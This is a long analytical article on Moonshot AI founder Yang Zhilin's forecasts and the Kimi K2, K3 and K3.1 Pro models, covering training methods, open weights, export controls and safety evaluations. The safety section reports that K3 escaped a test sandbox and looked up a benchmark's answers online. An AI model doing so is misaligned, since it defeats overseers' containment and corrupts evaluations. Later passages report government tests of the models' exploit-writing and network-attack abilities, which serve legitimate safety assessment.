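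In it, Yang compared a pure reasoning model to a brain in a fish tank, which can think indefinitely but has no connection with the outside world. An agent can search, run code, read the result and change its plan. Both use more tokens to finish a task, the reasoning model by thinking longer and the agent by taking more actions. Yang cited Claude as a model he thought was very strong as an agent but not especially strong at reasoning. At the November briefing, he had named interaction with the objective world as a weakness of current models, but ranked thinking first. By the following summer, he was treating action as a second way to scale.

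Yang valued coding agents but called coding only the "fingertips" of the hand. Code is easy to check, which makes it well suited to reinforcement learning, but he wanted a general agent that was also excellent at coding. He described AGI as a direction and doubted that any single step would achieve it overnight.

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released on 11 July 2025, was the company's first big attempt at such an agent. AI Proem calls it China's first open-source model with a trillion parameters. Moonshot's technical report on K2 describes how the developers created training data for it. They collected more than 3,000 real software tools, had models invent over 20,000 more, and generated agents and tasks to go with them. Other models played the users and simulated the tools' responses. A judge checked each attempt against a list of the task's requirements, and only successful attempts went into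 the training data. For coding tasks, Moonshot used real environments in which programs ran.

K2 was then trained with reinforcement learning, using automatic checks wherever an answer could be verified. For open-ended requests, such as a piece of writing, K2 judged its own answers against written criteria, and results from the verifiable tasks helped keep those judgments accurate. This self-assessment was an attempt to solve the general problems for which Yang had seen no complete solution in 2024. It is also the weaker half of the method, because a model that rates bad writing highly can train itself to produce more of it.

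K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, combined the two lines of work. It alternates between reasoning and using tools, and Moonshot said it could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. In the Reddit session a few days later, Yang and his colleagues attributed this ability to reinforcement learning on agent tasks, from the request to the final result. They said the reported training cost of $4.6 million was not an official figure, and that much of the cost lay in research and experiments. K2 Thinking scored 60.2 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and K3 scored 91.2 eight months later.

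### Getting more from each piece of data

Yang told Zhang that the data wall was an objective fact, so a company had to learn more from the good data it had. Part of his answer was the Muon optimizer, which would make 30 trillion good tokens act like 60 trillion, the same doubling of token efficiency he later described at AGI-Next. Adam, the usual optimizer, treats each parameter separately, while Muon also accounts for dependencies between parameters. The doubling assumes that an advantage measured in smaller experiments persists in the largest runs, but some problems appear only at full scale, as an instability in K2's training did.

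The K2 developers also created training data by having a language model rephrase factual texts in different styles. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, training ten times on the original text gave an accuracy of 23.8%, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. The amount of training text was about the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the variety. By Yang's definition this is partly self-generated data, although all the facts came from human authors.

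### Generated data in 2026

Outsiders can't easily measure how close laboratories have come to the February 2024 forecast. The clearest public figures are from 2025, and they differ widely. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that it had spent the equivalent of more than 10% of its pretraining cost on the later stages of training V3.2. By July 2025, xAI had apparently used almost as much computing power on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining. xAI's figure would put self-generated data at nearly half of the total, close to Yang's "majority", but DeepSeek's is far below that. No public breakdown of a 2026 model appears to confirm the ten-to-one ratio.

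There is much better evidence that reinforcement learning has mattered a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting unseen text) but capability scores of 127 and 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures from around the time that reasoning models appeared. Developers were increasing reinforcement learning, the computing power used to answer questions and the amount of written reasoning at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unclear. The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML V2, did not speed up. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The gains may therefore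 be largest on the kinds of task that developers train for, which would be a serious obstacle to the general agent Yang hopes for.

### Whether pretraining ran out

Yang's other forecast, that pretraining had half a generation to one generation left, can be compared with the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, which the company released in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, much as Yang did in 2024, and sees most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

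For a year after the Moonshot briefing, the loss curve fits Yang's predictions. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. The exception was the larger GPT-4.5, which had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. Its release in early 2025 fits Yang's expectation that leading laboratories would push pretraining further that year before turning elsewhere.

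The loss then began to fall much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for the evaluation group METR. Log-perplexity, another name for the loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by nearly 0.12 in nine months of 2026, more than in the previous three to four years. Raschka (2026) reads the same data as support for the claim in the title *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own pretraining loss curve, which also falls over time.

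The sharp bend may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than pretraining itself. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research in a few months. If so, OpenAI's difficulties partly explain the flat stretch that seemed to support Yang, and a one-time recovery partly explains the steep stretch. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that the bend is a measurement artefact, since OpenAI used only a small set of test data, but considers this unlikely.

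Unless the artefact reading is correct, Yang underestimated how much pretraining had left. He was right that reinforcement learning would drive the next round of progress, but pretraining became a source of large gains again instead of giving way to it. His own company had kept working on pretraining, with Muon and the changes to K3's architecture. The loss curve cannot show how much of the new pretraining text came from other models. If a large share did, the gains that count against his November 2024 estimate would also support his February 2024 forecast.

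## Larger rivals, open models and safety

Yang's forecasts about training applied to every laboratory, so they did not explain how a company with 80 employees could keep up with OpenAI or Google. Both interviewers raised this in February 2024. Yang told Overseas Unicorn that the head of an AGI company needs a "tech vision", or their own technical judgement, and must be able to act on it before other people agree, because a company that waits for agreement has too little time left to experiment. His example was OpenAI's early bet on scaling.

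### A small company with one product

Yang had seen the opposite as an intern at Google. He told Zhang Xiaojun that five people there would pursue their version of first principles while another five pursued theirs. Google Brain could produce the transformer but not ChatGPT, which also took engineering, product work and central planning. He thought it very difficult to build a new kind of organisation inside an old culture, which gave start-ups a chance. Start-ups also had to stay small. Moonshot had spent a long time at 30 to 40 people, and Yang believed AGI did not require a large staff.

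Moonshot AI concentrated on Kimi, its assistant for consumers, and did not sell to businesses. Yang expected user data to eventually improve AI more than a bigger base model would, and he thought this was already happening at the image generator Midjourney. Language models had not reached that point, because each new model made the data collected with the previous one nearly useless. Even so, he said that a company that cared too little about its users might never achieve AGI. This focus on users reflected his wish to combine OpenAI's idealism with ByteDance's commercial sense.

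ByteDance is also the hardest case for his theory. If user data decides the contest, the company with the most users has the advantage, and a start-up can hardly match the owner of TikTok. Alibaba, which develops the competing Qwen models, became Moonshot's biggest backer in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi*. Yang told Zhang that start-ups and large companies both competed and cooperated, and had different primary goals.

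### Zhu Xiaohu's case for applications

Zhu Xiaohu, managing partner of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures, invested only in applications of large models. As Zhang put it to Yang, Zhu argued that the hard part is finding product-market fit and that money doesn't help, because if ten people can't find it, neither will a hundred. Zhu also thought that training LLaMA, Meta's open model, for two or three months could produce something good enough to replace human workers at once. An investor who follows this advice loses little if an idea fails, whereas a model company has to raise huge sums before it knows what customers want.

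Yang replied to this with his remark about changing the world over ten to twenty years. He added that better models could wipe out an application company's whole market. Some start-ups had built customer-service dialogue systems piece by piece, and general language models then made their work obsolete. He accepted a few exceptions, such as copywriting, where the first version already provides most of the value. Zhang suggested that an application company could quietly upgrade its base model. Yang answered that the company couldn't make its model bigger than the leaders'. When Zhang asked about using open models, Yang said that they were behind closed ones and that the gap did not look temporary.

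His reply to Zhu therefore depended on open models staying behind, and Moonshot later weakened that premise with its own open models. For example, Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5, and Fortune reported in July 2026 that SpaceX planned to buy Cursor for $60 billion, more than the valuation reported for Moonshot that September. In July 2025, Moonshot engineer Justin Wong was still defending Yang's side of the argument. He wrote that most agent products were nothing without Claude, and cited Windsurf, a coding tool that had lost its access to Claude. But nobody can take back open weights that a company has downloaded, so Moonshot's releases now protect application companies from losing access that way.

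GSR had invested in Recurrent AI, Yang's first company. In November 2024, GSR was reportedly one of five investors in an arbitration case against him alleging that he had launched Moonshot without the necessary waivers from them.

### Doubao, fewer products and advertising

At the November 2024 briefing, a journalist asked Yang about Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. He said that competition in itself creates no value, and that AGI would be a great outcome no matter who achieved it. He did not explain how Kimi would keep its users while competing with a company with ByteDance's reach.

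Moonshot had tried several products at once, including Ohai, a rival to the chatbot service Character.AI, and Noisee, a video generator. Yang said the company decided in February or March 2024 to focus on Kimi. With three businesses, he said, Moonshot would be doing what the large companies did, with no advantage over them. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI’s Yang Zhilin Claims to Have Taken the Initiative* also describes the cuts as the company's own choice. Yang said that Moonshot had lost no talent, although several people who had worked on the overseas products reportedly left that month to start their own companies.

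Yang called user retention the most important target because he thought it tracked the quality of the technology. Asked what level of retention would satisfy him, he said, "Never ever." Yet Moonshot spent more on advertising in 2024 than any other Chinese AI company, according to figures from the analytics firm AppGrowing cited by ChinaTalk. Kimi had more than 36 million monthly users by November, though it is hard to tell how many came through advertising. In February 2025, Moonshot stopped most of its advertising on other companies' platforms to put the resources into its model. Wong said DeepSeek had shown that capability was the best advertisement.

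### From closed models to open ones

Yang had explained to Zhang why he expected open models to stay behind. Ordinary open-source software improves because many people contribute, but large models are built by a few central teams, and outsiders often lack the computing power to test their ideas at scale. Closed companies also attract more talent and capital. He said it would therefore most likely be unreasonable for a company with a leading model to open it, while companies that had fallen behind might open theirs because those models were already worthless. He also told Overseas Unicorn that the users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, were so scattered that its developers could improve only the base model.

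In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that drew worldwide attention. In The Wire China (2025), the newsletter author Tony Peng says that Moonshot then lost momentum and recovered with Kimi K2. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counts Moonshot among the start-ups that adjusted within months. Moonshot released the weights of both K2's base model and its finished version in July 2025.

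Yang did not explain the change at the time, but Wong did. Moonshot wanted recognition, and a closed K2 would have received much less. Outside developers could also do work that Moonshot lacked the staff for, and within 24 hours they had a compressed version of K2 running in MLX, a system for Apple computers. Wong considered discipline the most important reason. Anyone with the weights should be able to reproduce the model's performance, so a company can't rely on tricks in its own service to impress people.

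Moonshot also benefited more directly from DeepSeek's openness. Its engineer Liu Shaowei wrote that none of the designs his team tested could truly outperform the one in DeepSeek V3, so K2 kept most of it and raised the number of experts from 256 to 384. DeepSeek had already shown, at its own expense, that the design worked at full scale. Yang had thought open contributions would lack this kind of testing.

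A shortage of chips gave Chinese laboratories another reason to publish weights. Chan told Scientific American in an interview about K3 that an open release lets a laboratory use computing capacity that others have already built, because outside companies can run the model for customers. But Moonshot learns little from people who use Kimi on another company's servers, a drawback Yang had seen in Stable Diffusion. He had expected user data to become the main source of improvement.

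His 2024 reasoning can still explain K2, since Moonshot had fallen behind DeepSeek in public attention and behind American laboratories in capability. His broader claim about the gap also had support from Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu, a rival company and leading open developer. Tang told the AGI-Next conference in January 2026 that the gap with the United States might still be widening, according to ChinaTalk. He pointed out that most American models were closed, so successes among open models could make the gap look smaller than it was.

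### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 is harder to dismiss as a worthless model from a company that is behind. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot offered it through its own services on 16 July 2026, and TechInformed reports that the company has since released the weights under a custom licence. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places K3 very near the frontier at release. K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA v2 and second only to Claude Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests agents on office work. Moonshot did not price K3 as a cheap substitute, whereas DeepSeek had done so with R1.

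K3.1 Pro followed on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing power spent on the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The weights were available by 4 November on Moonshot AI's model page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, again under the company's own licence. The table combines prices with results from Moonshot's internal tests, some of which come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

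| | K3 | K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $3 / $15 | $2 / $10 |
| Long coding tasks | 55.95% | 61.2% |
| Share of false claims in a stress test | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Software flaws successfully exploited | 33.3% | 81.0% |

Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, gave the model 55 points on its overall index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each had 53. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among those K3.1 Pro overtook.

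In February 2024, Yang told Zhang that the top Chinese companies might lead in some respects within two or three years. That was a good forecast, judging by the October scores. Open models still trailed closed ones, as he had claimed, but the best open model was only three points behind the best closed one and ahead of most others. K3.1 Pro also cost half as much as Opus 5.5. Yang had also predicted a "superstar premium" lasting at least five years, in which the best model is far more popular than one only slightly worse. If he was right, Moonshot earns little from its own service while its model is in second place, so it loses less revenue by giving the weights away.

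### Chips and distillation

Yang told Zhang in February 2024 that the quoted price of a GPU machine had once jumped from 260 to 340 in a day, but that he did not expect chips to be a major bottleneck for the next one to two years. In July 2026, soon after that period ended, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had broken US export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the claim by late July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary from the broadcaster CNA.

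Chinese laboratories could also use Nvidia chips by renting capacity in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November now requires licences for many of those chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot would expect the gap between major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Having a small team with good judgement would be much less of an advantage at that pace.

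The other accusation concerns distillation. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Fortune reports that Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate but objects when competitors use it to acquire powerful capabilities quickly and cheaply. No public reply from Moonshot to the agencies has been found. K3's training data could have included another model's outputs, and the published weights don't show where the data came from. Those outputs could not have supplied K3's architecture, which Moonshot developed and published.

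### Yang's remarks on safety

Zhang asked Yang about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has repeatedly warned about AI. Yang replied that Hinton's concern showed great confidence in how far the technology would develop, which made him the opposite of LeCun. He did not say whether Hinton was right to worry. When Zhang asked how Yang would protect humanity if he led the most successful AGI company, he said the question was premature. He added that Moonshot was willing to cooperate with others in society and to put more safety measures in its models. Asked what he would least like to see from AGI, he did not name anything and said he was rather optimistic.

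He gave Overseas Unicorn a more substantial answer on interpretability, the effort to understand how a model produces its outputs. He said explanations are a matter of trust, and that if a model almost never hallucinates, nobody needs an explanation because its answers are correct. He added that a chain of thought could also serve as an explanation, and that with the right data, scaling could help with alignment, the work of making a model behave as intended.

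This covers mistakes but leaves out models that reach a correct answer by unacceptable means. Constantin reports that in August 2026 K3 escaped a test sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and looked online for a benchmark's answers. Answers found that way may be correct. A chain of thought would help only if it accurately described what the model was doing.

Yang returned to the subject in a January 2026 talk by quoting a conversation with Kimi, a model Moonshot had trained. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the reason to keep developing AGI was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and fear must not halt progress. This is an argument against stopping altogether, but not against slower development or stricter tests before a release, which are compatible with eventually reaching AGI.

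### What tests of K3 found

The most detailed outside test appeared on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing K3's weights. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes asked K3 to write exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June. The most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run its own code on the target, which K3 did in none of the 41 tasks and the strongest models did in 20 on average.

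The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models were tested without their usual safeguards, so the scores compare only ability, and members of the public would find those models harder to misuse.

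In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) examined honesty, resistance to jailbreaks and other behaviour both on Moonshot's own service, with reasoning and a content filter switched on, and on an outside host running the official weights with neither. The second setting matters because a filter on Moonshot's servers does not apply to copies run elsewhere. However, because reasoning and filtering changed together, a difference in results between the two settings would not show which change caused it.

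Moonshot said it had removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills. The company says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters report. It is unclear whether this aim is part of a wider safety framework with fixed limits and tests.

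The filtering had a modest effect, by Moonshot's own figures. In its test, a version trained without the filtering exploited 90.5% of the flaws, and the released model exploited 81%. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, but the released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so the filtering presumably affected only the training added since July. Moonshot's stated aim is also relative to closed models, so if they become better at hacking, it can release more dangerous weights and still meet that aim.

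### Whether such weights should be public

Moonshot argues that open models improve security because more organisations can use them to inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* recounts an incident in July that supports this. After an OpenAI agent compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its defence. The commentary also argues that if America banned the models, everyone else would still have access to them. That is a good argument against a ban in one country, but it doesn't show that the release was safe.

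The main argument against releasing an open model is that the release is permanent. A company that runs a closed model can block a user, watch for attacks or add a safeguard after discovering a problem. AsiaOne notes that the developer of an open model largely loses these options once copies have spread. Someone with enough computing power can also retrain the model on the material Moonshot removed. Releasing K3 in July was easier to defend than releasing K3.1 Pro in November, because K3's ability was limited and K3.1 Pro scored far higher on Moonshot's own test of exploiting flaws. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored higher still, at 85.7%, so withholding only K3.1 Pro would have achieved less than the gap between Moonshot's two models suggests.

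In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software vulnerabilities. Anyone abroad can download open weights, so the final wording could affect what Moonshot is allowed to publish.

Tang Jie of Zhipu has argued publicly that security comes from openness (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Yang has said very little on the subject by comparison. His known 2024 remarks on open models concern competition, and his remarks on safety do not mention model weights. Moonshot made its case for releasing K3.1 Pro in company statements.
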